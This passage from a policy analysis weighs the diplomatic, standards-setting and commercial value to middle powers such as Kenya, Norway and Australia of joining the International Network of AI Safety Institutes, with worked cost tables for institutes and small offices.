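Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, makes a broader case against trying to influence AI from outside the United States and China. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that safety advocates overrate what middle powers can do about how frontier models are developed. (A middle power is a country with real weight that is neither of those two.)

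Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement has been delayed repeatedly. He considers the safety chapter of the code of practice an effective tool, but doubts that the EU could enforce it against serious opposition. A developer that found a rule too burdensome could ask the US government for help. He also thinks such efforts do harm, because they make AI safety look like a foreign imposition to Americans and, at home, use up scarce leverage on a global cause. He would rather safety advocates helped their own countries defend themselves against the misuse of AI and its economic effects.

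If Leicht is right, the first premise of the seat-at-the-table argument is weaker than it looks, because even an excellent standard will not change how a company develops its models if the US government helps the company avoid it.

The Network's guidance covers how to measure models, and a country can use good measurements even if it has no power over the developer. A Kenyan bank or a Canadian hospital has to decide whether a model works well enough for its customers or patients. The members wrote the guidance partly to help businesses and governments make such decisions. This is close to what Leicht wants middle powers to focus on.

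Leicht also concedes that outside influence used to work best when mid-level officials settled technical questions while politicians and the public paid little attention. That is a fair description of how the Network writes guidance. Leicht believes those conditions are gone because governments now see AI as a matter of national power. The 2026 disputes over access to models support this view, but the technical work continued. The members met in Seoul and completed their guidance within days of the United States lifting its export controls on Anthropic's models.

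His objection is therefore a strong argument against joining in the hope of restraining frontier developers, but a much weaker one against joining to get better tests of the AI a government buys.

### Three ways for institutes to help set standards

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed three models in 2024, before the Network first met. It rated each model on how quickly it could respond to changes in AI, how legitimate other countries would find it, and how much expertise it would have.

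| Who would work together | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, and the EU | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| All the members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low |

Although these ratings are untested judgements, the trade-off is plausible. A small group of friendly countries with technical staff can move fast, but countries outside it can question why they should follow rules they had no part in making.

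Under the first model, the institutes would agree on standards for themselves through the Network and could later submit them to SC 42. This model would suit subjects such as safety thresholds and testing methods, but most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff. The Network has come closest to this model, although it has produced guidance rather than standards. With Kenya as a member, it is slightly less limited to rich countries than in the proposal.

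The second model would aim for basic rules that build trust between the two leading AI powers, such as plans for responding to incidents. That model looks unlikely now that NIST lists countering "authoritarian influence" among its reasons for taking part in the Network.

The third would use the existing international committee, with the institutes advising their national delegations. It would suit shared terminology and other standards that need wide participation. Institutes could also make the committee less dependent on industry, since the national standards bodies mostly lack deep expertise in AI and have to get it from outside.

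A government does not need to join the Network to use the third model. Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia all take part in SC 42, where each has the same vote as the United States. A country with one expert to spare could assign that person to Network guidance, which is quicker to influence but which others may ignore, or to formal standards, which take longer but may end up in law. The expert could also do some of both, and use the Network to find out early what other countries are likely to propose. Two governments can also share their plans directly. Under ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two countries regularly exchange information about their work on AI safety standards and take part in discussions with standards bodies.

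## Diplomatic representation

Membership in the Network can be useful to a foreign ministry even if the country never changes the guidance. The country's specialists can meet the same foreign colleagues about twice a year and learn whom to contact. Other governments may start to treat the country as a serious participant in discussions of AI. It can also represent people the other members might overlook, such as speakers of its language.

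### Kenya, the only African member

Kenya had more to gain from this kind of recognition than most members, because it joined without an institute of its own and is the only African member.

At the San Francisco launch, Philip Thigo, the president's technology envoy, explained why Kenya was joining. *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, a report by the state broadcaster KBC, quotes his hope that the Network would "share knowledge, and avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation". He presumably used "fragmented governance" to mean different rules in each country. Mabonga reported that Thigo told a plenary session the Network's shared approaches should make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations".

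Neither report mentions Thigo asking for early access to models or help building an institute. Status was clearly part of the appeal, though. He called Kenya a "founding member", and both state outlets stressed that it was the only African one.

His appearance in San Francisco seems to be the only clear public record of a Kenyan official at a Network meeting. Kenya was the only member absent from the Vancouver meeting in July 2025, where the group photograph, as captioned by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has nine names, presumably one for each of the other members. There is no public explanation, and the cause may have been something ordinary, such as a travel budget or a visa. Accounts of the later meetings in San Diego and Seoul list Kenya as a member but do not record who attended, so Kenyans may well have been there.

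Singapore and Britain published the results of the exercise on AI agents in time for the Vancouver meeting. Those results covered the Kenyan team's fraud tasks, although apparently no Kenyan attended.

The team got public credit as co-authors of the reports on both the multilingual and the agents exercise. In their 2026 study of the exercises, Adan and colleagues record this kind of recognition separately from independence. They also distinguish between two kinds of say over a test:

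- authority over the framework, which includes deciding what counts as harm, how to score answers and how to analyse the results;
- authority over content, which means supplying tasks, data or languages within a framework that somebody else has set.

Kenya gained some of the second kind between the two exercises, but Adan and colleagues still class its role as "extractive collaboration", their term for contributing labour, data or limited design work to evaluations that others control. They connect this to Png's earlier idea of a "paradox of participation", in which poorer countries formally take part in governance but have no say over money or priorities.

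"Extractive" seems too harsh a word for these exercises. Kenya's team chose its own fraud tasks, signed its own sections and could use the published results like everyone else. But the distinction is useful to diplomats, because a country can be recognized as a contributor long before others let it set the agenda.

### Speaking for a language and a region

Kenya has a good claim to represent Swahili speakers. In its section of the report by Seah and colleagues, the Kenyan team notes that Swahili is also a national and official language in Tanzania and Uganda, and is common in Rwanda, Burundi and parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo. People use it in clinics, schools and banks, where an unsafe AI agent could do real harm. None of those other countries has a seat, so Kenya's work may help people well beyond its borders.

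A test can include a language that no member represents, as happened with Yoruba, Telugu and Hindi. Kenya's membership added people who could choose realistic Kenyan scams, judge the answers and write up what they found.

Kenya's claim to speak for Africa is weaker. There is no public sign that other African governments asked Kenya to represent them or that Kenya consults them before meetings. Kenyan officials can describe problems that their neighbours probably share, but they cannot commit other governments to a position.

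### One seat for 27 countries

The EU has a mandate to speak for its 27 member countries, and its AI Office represents them in the Network. France also has its own seat.

The EU's seat gives a small member country such as Estonia representation without the expense of its own institute. CSIS expected the AI Office's safety unit to have about 50 staff, when the more established institutes had 20 to 30. Estonia could hardly build a team of that size by itself. *Safer together*, which sets out the think tank The Future Society's ideas for the Network, treats the EU's seat as a model for "regional AISIs", through which groups of countries could take part without each having an institute.

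In return, Estonia gives up control over what its representative says. Estonian officials who want the Network to discuss something must first persuade the AI Office, which has 26 other countries to consider.

The choice of test languages suggests what countries can lose by sharing a seat. The EU has 24 official languages, but the multilingual exercise and the fraud and leakage tests used only two of them, English and French. According to Vij and colleagues, the organisers of the multilingual exercise wanted a mix of languages with more and less training data, and the institutes had fluent speakers of every language chosen. France had its own staff to grade the French answers. German, Italian and Polish were not tested, although Germany, Italy and Poland were represented in the Network. French might have been included even without France's separate seat, since Canada could also have supplied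 French speakers, but sharing a seat evidently did not get the other languages included.

The AI Office had little say in the design of the exercises either. Adan and colleagues use it as their example of "execution without design", or running tests that others have planned. A large staff and legal powers do not by themselves put a member in charge of shared work, though the AI Office may not have wanted to lead it.

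### Proposals to change who is heard

The Network has published no rules on admission or voting, so it could still organise itself in several ways. Three think tanks proposed ways to do so before its first meeting in 2024. Their proposals would have quite different effects on small countries, and the members do not appear to have adopted any of them.

**Tiers of membership.** Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Adan and colleagues proposed three levels in 2024.

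| Tier | Who would qualify | What they could do | What they would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Take part in everything and help run the Network |
| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning | Join working groups, use some resources, watch decisions without a vote | Contribute to the working groups |
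| Observer | Other countries, international bodies, universities and companies | Join particular projects | Give expert advice |

Core members would also need strong cybersecurity, because they could see everything the group shared. Adan and colleagues thought countries that existing members distrust, including China, might be able to join at the lower tiers.

Under the reform, Kenya, which is already in the Network, would probably become an associate until it opened its planned institute. It can now hold up a joint text, at least in principle, but as an associate it could only observe the others' decisions. New Zealand or Norway, which are outside the Network, would gain a way to join that does not exist now.

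Associate status might also be good for Kenya in practice. An associate could concentrate on one working group, such as one on fraud, without having to help run the whole Network. Adan and colleagues also suggested joint funding, which could pay for members that cannot afford to take part. A country that missed a meeting may benefit more from a travel grant than from a vote.

The Future Society wanted a central secretariat to arrange meetings, coordinate research, manage admissions, draft the terms of membership and represent the Network abroad. Whoever runs such an office has a lot of influence over whose views are heard. *Safer together* compares three versions of a secretariat.

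| Who would run it | Main benefits | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Members in turn, as in the G7 | Every region gets a chance to set the agenda | Priorities shift and each handover loses experience |
| One country permanently | Continuity and an experienced staff | The host may dominate, which could put some regions off |
| An international organisation such as the UN or the OECD | Wider legitimacy, contact with countries that have no institute, fees in proportion to GDP | Slow procedures and less attention to frontier models |

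With ten members and one-year terms, Kenya would run a rotating office only once a decade and would have to find the staff for it, though rotation still sounds like the best arrangement for a small country. A permanent host would spare Kenya that work, but someone else would choose the topics. Britain's current role as coordinator could become permanent or start to rotate.

In 2024, Adan and colleagues preferred a mix of permanent and rotating places. The most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, would have permanent places, and one to three places would rotate among other core members. If all eight remaining members qualified and served for a year at a time, each would get a turn every eight years with one rotating place, or about every two years and eight months with three. Kenya would not get a turn while it was an associate.

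If an international organisation ran the office, the choice of organisation would matter a great deal. Kenya is an experienced UN member and hosts the UN's environment programme in Nairobi. Kenya and Singapore do not belong to the OECD, so both would want a guarantee of equal treatment if it ran the office. Norway and New Zealand belong to both the UN and the OECD.

Adan and colleagues thought it might be wasteful for every country to build an institute just to join the Network. They suggested that regional bodies could represent many countries instead. An East African institute, for example, could test models in Swahili for several countries. Uganda and Rwanda would gain a voice in the Network at low cost. Kenya could speak for its neighbours with their consent, but it would have to share a position it now holds alone, unless it kept its own seat as France has.

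The EU may be a difficult model to copy. Its members already had common institutions, a shared budget and a joint AI law for the AI Office to enforce. Another region would have to create much of that first, or settle for a looser body whose representative had to check every position with several governments.

CSIS argued that members who contribute more money, time and expertise should have more say in the Network's direction. This would reward the countries that do most of the work and encourage the others to invest. CSIS expected that the United States and Britain would then lead the Network, and said it wanted the United States to lead.

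If a network weighted votes by contribution, the effect on a small country would depend on how the members measured contributions. In 2024 CSIS put the budget of Britain's institute at about $65 million a year and most others at around $10 million. Suppose a network has ten members, of which one spends $65 million, eight spend $10 million each and one spends $1 million. If votes were proportional to spending, the largest spender would have 45% of them and the smallest 0.7%, compared with 10% each under equal voting.

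CSIS also counted expertise, which would help Kenya. Ten fraud tasks based on Kenyan life cost little to write, but no other member was likely to write them. Members would have to decide how much such work is worth compared with paying for servers, and those who pay for the servers would have the most influence over that decision.

The 2026 study by Adan and colleagues points to a deeper problem with the CSIS rule, which is that it could make an early lead permanent. In the joint exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models, so they were in the best position to make the next large contribution, and the rule would give them more say for it. CSIS expected roles to shift as institutes matured, but that requires someone to give newer members larger jobs before they have earned them.

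### Leaders who spoke without a seat

Two international texts from the autumn of 2026 show how much diplomatic standing a country can have without belonging to the Network.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Norway is not a member of the Network, and Finland takes part only through the EU. The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels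 of capability.

This goes well beyond anything the Network has publicly agreed. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it, according to the Finnish president's office in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). By the next day, support had grown to 21 countries and the European Commission, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

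The second text, the Paris Declaration of 9 November, came out of a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The table sorts the countries behind both texts by their place in the Network.

| Place in the Network | Supported the September Call at its launch | Signed the Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Own seat | Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore | Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom |
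| Only through the EU | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain | Finland, Netherlands |
| None | Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, South Africa, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Bahrain, Norway, Sierra Leone |

Membership was evidently not required to take part in either. Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call on behalf of the European Commission, but the leaders of eight EU countries also signed it. Germany's leader was among them, while France's was not on the first list. EU governments seem content to let the AI Office represent them in technical discussions, but many of their leaders want their own names on political texts.

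African countries did not rely on Kenya either. Kenyan President William Ruto and South African President Cyril Ramaphosa supported the Call. In Paris, Sierra Leone signed the declaration, but Kenya was not on the list the Dutch government published the next day. The declaration was open to new endorsements, so Kenya may have joined since.

The list grew quickly. An early version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes only six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France, the host, had supported the Call in September. Supporting the Call seems to have helped countries join the list early more than membership of the Network did, although six countries are too few to prove it.

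The wording of the call differs between national versions. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits it.

Signing the declaration may not be worth much. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth. Still, the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for tests and findings. If they do, non-member countries will be able to see more of what members see.

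Kenya's standing depends on more than the Network. Thigo's place on the UN's advisory body on AI predates the Network. In December 2025 Kenya led the UN Environment Assembly to adopt the first global resolution on AI and environmental sustainability, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. In July 2026 a Kenyan university, JKUAT, became a founding member of a UN-supported network for building AI skills.

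Opoku describes Kenya's seat in the Network as part of a strategy to gain a place in AI governance. That is plausible, but Washington may also have invited Kenya partly because the country already had an active technology envoy.

Declarations are less likely to produce regular contact between specialists, since a president can sign one without any of the country's testers meeting anyone. Norway found another way to get this contact by signing a statement with Britain three days after the Paris meeting. The British Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out plans for closer cooperation between Britain's AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway. The two governments intend to share good practice in testing and security, exchange knowledge about the abilities and risks of advanced AI, and look for practical projects.

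Norway's statement with Britain creates no legal obligations, but neither does the Network. The statement links Norway to only one institute, while a seat in the Network would give it nine other members to talk to. However, Britain's institute is among the best resourced and currently coordinates the Network. Norway also had much to offer Britain, including clean energy, computing infrastructure and defence cooperation. Sierra Leone would probably find it harder to get such an agreement, so a seat in the Network could be worth more to it than to Norway, provided it could afford to keep sending the same specialists to meetings.

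## Commercial opportunities

Supporters of the Network also expect it to bring business. Common tests could make it cheaper to sell AI products in several countries, trusted testing could encourage people at home to use AI, and countries that are good at testing could sell testing services abroad.

### One product, ten sets of tests

In its 2024 paper, CSIS warned that a company might have to prove a product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions, which would be inefficient and often too expensive. It saw the Network as one place where governments could agree on a common language for AI safety and so lower future barriers to trade. Microsoft, which would benefit from lower barriers, helped to fund the paper. *AI regulation*, a study by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the British government, also found that differences between countries' rules may cause friction in trade.

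Governments could agree on a testing method but still require a test at home. Under mutual recognition, they would accept tests done in one another's countries, without having to agree on how safe a product must be. CSIS compares shared definitions to a measuring stick on which each government can choose its own pass mark, as happens with cars and aircraft.

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI customer service agent in ten countries that all require a safety test. In each country it spends $80,000 on preparing for the local method, $70,000 on the test and $50,000 on local extras, such as checks in the national language. These prices are invented.

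| Arrangement | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate regimes | 10 × ($80,000 + $70,000 + $50,000) | $2,000,000 |
| One method, but a test in each country | $80,000 + 10 × ($70,000 + $50,000) | $1,280,000 |
| Mutual recognition, with local extras | $80,000 + $70,000 + 10 × $50,000 | $650,000 |
| One regime, with extras only at home | $80,000 + $70,000 + $50,000 | $200,000 |

A common method saves about a third of the cost, and mutual recognition saves another third. Mutual recognition may not be wise, however, because models behaved differently in different languages in the Network's exercises. Governments would therefore have good reason to keep some of their additional tests.

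Small markets could benefit most. If the company expected to earn $100,000 in Kenya before testing costs, it would not pay $200,000 to enter, or even the $120,000 that a Kenyan test would cost under a common method. It would pay $50,000 for the local extras, and Kenyan customers would get a product they would otherwise lack.

But the example assumes every country requires a test. Most of the Network's institutes have no legal power over companies, so a developer can usually sell in those countries without passing an institute's test. For now, mutual recognition would remove few barriers. It would become more valuable if governments made testing compulsory, as the leaders behind the September 2026 Call want.

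### What the members have agreed

The Network does not appear to have adopted mutual recognition. *Safer together* suggested it before the launch, so that a model tested by one institute would gain credibility with all the others. Nothing the Network has published since then commits members to accepting each other's results.

The members have done some of the groundwork for accepting each other's tests, since their points of consensus and July guidance should make tests easier to repeat and compare. A government could hardly accept a foreign test without knowing how the tester ran it. But the members would also have to decide which laboratories to trust, how long a result stays valid when developers keep updating their models, and who is responsible if a product passes and then causes harm. They have shown no public sign of starting on any of this.

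A company could not use the joint exercises as a certificate either. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the pilot did not aim to produce new findings about safety, and the agent exercise did not name the models it tested.

Some work outside the Network is closer to what exporters need. Britain's national accreditation service, UKAS, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that accreditation based on global standards could help British firms enter foreign markets. However, such a certificate covers how a company manages AI and does not show that a particular model is safe.

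Two governments could also recognise each other's tests without waiting for the other eight, for example by adding mutual recognition to a partnership like the one between Britain and Canada.

If the Network adopted mutual recognition, countries outside it might still benefit. A New Zealand software company could have its product tested in Singapore and then sell it in all ten members' markets. New Zealand's testing companies would be worse off, because members might not accept their results. The value of membership would therefore depend largely on whether a country wanted to sell testing as well as software.

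Mutual recognition would also create losers among the members. In the example, testers in ten countries earn $70,000 each under separate regimes, but only one of them does under mutual recognition. In a country with inexperienced testers, software companies might save money while testing companies lose most of their customers. So a finance ministry should not simply add the gains from easier trade to the gains from a bigger testing industry.

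### Trust and adoption at home

Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the American institute, told CSIS that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". CSIS compares safety work to a car's brakes, which give people the confidence to drive faster. Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, made a similar case in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources press release announcing the country's institute, saying that AI could raise productivity and living standards if Australians adopted it "properly and safely".

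Increased AI use is a reason to join the Network only if membership improves testing, people notice the improvement, and their greater trust leads them to use AI more.

The best evidence on what people notice comes from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which reports on focus groups with 35 members of the public. Participants tended to judge technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark. They cared as much about who had checked a product as about how it was checked, and did not trust checks by a profit-driven developer alone. These findings support having a public institute, but they offer less support for the Network, which has no mark to put on a product and writes mainly for specialists.

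Businesses may be a more promising audience. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for the same study, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. Clearer tests might persuade some of the others to go ahead with an AI project. They could use the Network's guidance for such tests, but so could businesses in non-member countries.

Many Australians evidently use AI even though they are wary of it. Gilbert + Tobin's *Can AI jump start productivity and by how much*, an Australian law firm's review of the evidence, reports that more than 70% of Australian employees use generative AI tools, but only 30% of Australians believe AI's benefits outweigh its risks, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Distrust may matter more where an organisation has to answer for the result, such as when a hospital considers using AI to read scans.

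### Where the Australian figures come from

Australian supporters of an AI safety institute often quote very large sums. In its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025), the charity Good Ancestors put the value of AI adoption to Australia at between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year by 2030, and used this range to argue that the government should fund an institute. Australia had already joined the Network by then, so the charity was not arguing for membership.

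The lower figure comes from *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023), by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia. Based on the tasks that make up each occupation, they estimated that generative AI could automate 22% of working hours and help with another 22%. Their model put its value at A$45 billion, A$75 billion or A$115 billion a year by 2030, depending on the speed of adoption. About 70% of the value came from higher productivity, 20% from better quality and 10% from new products.

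The source of the upper figure is less clear, but it is probably McKinsey's 2019 study *Australia's automation opportunity*, which put the gain at A$1.1 trillion to A$4 trillion over 15 years. McKinsey was estimating the effects of automation in general, well before today's AI models existed. It also expected automation to displace 3.5 million to 6.5 million full-time jobs, though it thought new jobs would bring the country back close to full employment.

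Good Ancestors also wrote that fast adoption would be worth 156% more than slow adoption, which made public trust "a critical economic factor". The percentage is the gap between Microsoft and the Tech Council's highest and lowest scenarios:

*(115 − 45) ÷ 45 ≈ 1.56*

Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* presents the same gap as a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust", since 115 is about 2.6 times 45. But the model varied the speed of adoption, not the level of trust. Microsoft and the Tech Council listed trust as one of a dozen challenges, along with the cost of investment, workers' skills and regulatory certainty. Higher trust might close part of the gap, but their figures don't measure how much.

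A newer estimate makes A$600 billion look far too high. In August 2026 EY-Parthenon, the strategy arm of the consultancy EY, calculated that AI could add A$95–116 billion to the Australian economy by 2036. The top of that range is less than a fifth of A$600 billion, even though it is for a date six years later.

Some of these numbers also come from companies that sell AI. OpenAI repeated the A$115 billion figure in its economic plan for Australia. The University of Sydney's *Big tech says AI could boost economy* (2025) urges caution about OpenAI's claims because the company has a commercial interest in how Australia regulates AI.

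Good Ancestors' argument is stronger when it starts from the cost. It proposed spending A$8–50 million a year on an institute. The lowest estimate of the gains from AI is A$45 billion, so an institute costing A$50 million would pay for itself by increasing those gains by about 0.11%. A good institute might reasonably achieve such a small increase. But the calculation shows only how much the institute would have to achieve. To justify a seat in the Network in the same way, a government would need to know how much the seat added to what the institute could do alone.

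### Selling AI assurance

AI assurance is the business of testing, auditing and certifying AI systems. Good Ancestors expects the world market for it to reach $276 billion by 2030 and thinks Australia could win a share because it has experience in mining safety, aviation standards and food biosecurity.

*Assuring growth* (2024), a report by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, uses the same forecast more cautiously, saying that the market "could" reach that size and that the products do not yet exist at scale. Its definition of the market includes software, hardware and services for managing AI risks, so a company that tests models would compete for only part of the total.

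Forecasts depend heavily on how the market is defined. Gartner (2026), a research company, expects the market for securing AI to be worth $4.8 billion in 2027 and $7.7 billion in 2028. A one per cent share would be worth $2.76 billion a year in the $276 billion market, but $77 million in Gartner's 2028 market. The smaller sum would matter to a few Australian companies but would hardly affect the national economy.

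Britain has the best data on an existing AI assurance industry. DSIT counted 524 firms and estimated that they added £1.01 billion to the economy and employed 12,572 people.

| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms that also sell assurance | 182 |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 |
| Businesses that use AI and do assurance in-house | 33 |

The specialised companies contributed about £360 million of the total. A 2023 government study found only 17 of them, so this part of the industry seems to have grown quickly. DSIT calculated that the whole market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. The British government's roadmap puts the 2035 figure at £18.8 billion, provided that Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption.

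The Network cannot have created the industry that DSIT measured, because DSIT published its count on 6 November 2024, two weeks before the Network launched. DSIT attributed Britain's promise in this field to venture capital and the country's strength in finance and professional services. The Social Market Foundation also credits the country's AI safety institute with giving Britain a head start, but the institute predates the Network by a year.

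Membership has not solved the industry's basic problems since then either. According to the British roadmap, buyers cannot easily tell how good assurance services are. In June 2026 an industry and professional consortium began work on a code of ethics and a list of the skills that testers need. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, notes that the field still had no agreed skills framework, clear career path or professional body. Investors, insurers and buyers were already asking for evidence that AI systems work safely, so demand seemed to exceed supply.

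Preferences for domestic firms could also limit exports. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain to use domestic firms to test AI in its most important infrastructure, and think its AI Security Institute could help set the requirements. This would bring work to British testers, but if Australia and Canada did the same, British firms could not compete for some of the most valuable foreign contracts.

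### Is there any direct evidence?

There is very little public evidence in contracts, exports or companies' choice of location that membership brings business.

The closest thing to a contract is Australia's use of outside research partners, some of them companies, in the joint tests. There seems to be no public record of whether the government paid them, how much it paid, or whether the work brought them customers.

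Neither of the British government's two studies gives a figure for assurance exports, but DSIT writes that differences in frameworks and terminology restrict world trade in assurance. In response, it started work with America's NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory on a guide to terms, which it could do without the Network.

Singapore does not seem to have published an export figure either. Its AI Verify Foundation launched a Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025, which pairs testing companies with organisations that use generative AI. The pilot probably helps a testing company more than Singapore's membership of the Network does, because it introduces the company to a customer. But another country could set up a similar programme without joining the Network.

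Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that a British ecosystem grew up around the AI Security Institute and the Bletchley summit, and they name GovAI, Apollo Research and Faculty AI as examples. Faculty dates from 2014 and GovAI from 2018, so neither started because of the institute, although both may have grown because of it. They also credit the ecosystem with 12,500 jobs, but that is DSIT's count for the whole assurance market, including AI developers.

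The Australian MP Kate Chaney wrote in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that testing and compliance work tends to cluster in countries with strong institutions, but she named no company that had moved for that reason. AI companies do open offices in London, but they also go there for staff, investors and customers.

No study seems to isolate the effect of Network membership on trade, AI adoption or assurance sales. Members could start by asking their testing companies how many foreign customers they have and whether any of those customers mentioned the Network.

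### Published methods and early knowledge

A testing company in Auckland or Bangalore can follow the Network's methods even if its government is not a member, because the July guidance and Britain's Inspect software are both public. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, including some in the United States.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri still expect British firms to have an edge, because they can hire people who trained on Inspect and work with the team that improves it. That is plausible, since people who build a tool know things about it that aren't in the manual. But this advantage comes from being near the team, not from belonging to the Network. Companies in Kenya and Canada, which are members, are no closer to the British programmers than companies in Norway, which is not.

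Membership could give companies earlier knowledge of what the next guidance will recommend. The finished document came out about seven months after the San Diego meeting, long enough to train staff or adapt a product, but the head start was shorter because NIST's draft and the members' points of consensus were both published within about two and a half months. Officials would also have to pass on what they heard, and they might hesitate to favour particular companies. Some companies attended the San Diego meeting themselves and did not need a government to brief them.

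Reputation may be a more lasting advantage. Chaney argues that countries build it early and reinforce it over time. Customers who cannot judge a test may well choose a tester with official experience. Britain's institute earned its reputation mostly by testing frontier models before the Network existed. A little-known company from Kenya or South Korea would have more to gain from working on an official international exercise, particularly if the report named the company and described its work.

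## Money, staff and attention

The Network has no published fee, so a member's main expense is staff time, plus travel and a share of the joint tests. Running an institute costs far more, but a government that includes that expense will overestimate the cost of joining, because a country can do either without the other. Kenya is a member without having an institute, and India runs one but is not a member.

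### What institutes cost

| Member | Budget | Period | US dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million, then £60 million a year | 2025/26, then to 2029/30 | $88 million, then $80 million |
| United States | $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | $10 million |
| Singapore | About A$11 million a year | Current in July 2026 | $7.7 million |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | $7.2 million |
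| Australia | A$29.4 million | Four years | $5.1 million |

The conversions use $1.34 to the pound, the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and roughly 70 US cents to the Canadian or Australian dollar.

Three of the five budgets come from official sources. Britain's is in its research spending plans (DSIT, 2025), and Canada's is in a ministerial briefing, *Question Period Note* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2025). Members of Congress gave the American figure in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Australian and Singaporean figures are from *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026), an article by a law professor in Sydney. Singapore's budget may not be new money. Araujo and colleagues recorded $37 million in set-up funding there in 2022, or $7.4 million a year if spread over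 five years.

There is less information about the other members. Araujo and colleagues could not establish what Japan or France spent in 2024, and they had only a set-up figure of €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office.

Three of these budgets may soon grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises AISI another £120 million. If that covers the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have £100 million a year instead of £60 million. McLauchlan's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026) reports that Canada's institute will share more than C$200 million with three national research institutes. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16 million for the American centre on top of its $11 million base. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) puts the new total at $28 million rather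 than $27 million. Congress was still working on the budget when they presented the update in June.

Current staff numbers are harder to find than budgets. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. NIST lists 93 posts for all its work on AI but gives no separate figure for the centre.

Every budget in the table except Britain's is still at or below the roughly $10 million that CSIS found typical in 2024, even though AI models have become far more capable since then. Weatherall puts OpenAI's 2025 spending on research and development at $19 billion, which is more than 160 times the five budgets combined.

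### A budget for a small office

Suppose a small country wants to join the Network without setting up an institute. It hires three people, sends two of them to the Network's two meetings each year and joins one test like the 2025 multilingual exercise. The salaries below are those NIST lists for its proposed new posts, plus 37% for benefits, as in NIST's request. The other prices are guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
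|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Senior scientist $169,000, scientist $144,000, assistant $78,000 | $391,000 |
| Benefits | 37% of salaries | $145,000 |
| Travel | Four trips at $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Translation and grading | 699 prompts at $10 each; 1,398 answers, graded twice at five minutes a time and $50 an hour | $19,000 |
| Computing and model fees | Enough for a modest test | $25,000 |
| Office and equipment | 15% of salaries and benefits | $80,000 |
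| **Total** | | **$684,000** |

Pay makes up more than three-quarters of the total. If local salaries were half the American ones, the office would cost about $376,000. That estimate may be too low, because people who can test advanced AI can often find work abroad.

Nearly all of this is the cost of membership, since the country would not otherwise have the office. A country that already has an institute would pay less. It might assign one specialist to the Network full-time and another half-time, at an average full-time cost of $199,000 a year including benefits. With the same travel and test costs, membership would use about $367,000 a year. That is just under 5% of a budget the size of Singapore's institute's, and most of it would cover the time of people already on the payroll.

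### A budget on Singapore's scale

The second option is a full institute with $7.7 million a year. There is no public breakdown of Singapore's spending, so the table divides the $7.7 million by type of cost in the same proportions as NIST's $16 million request.

| Item | Share | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 32% | $2.44 million |
| Contracts and outside research | 37% | $2.88 million |
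| Equipment, communications and supplies | 25% | $1.93 million |
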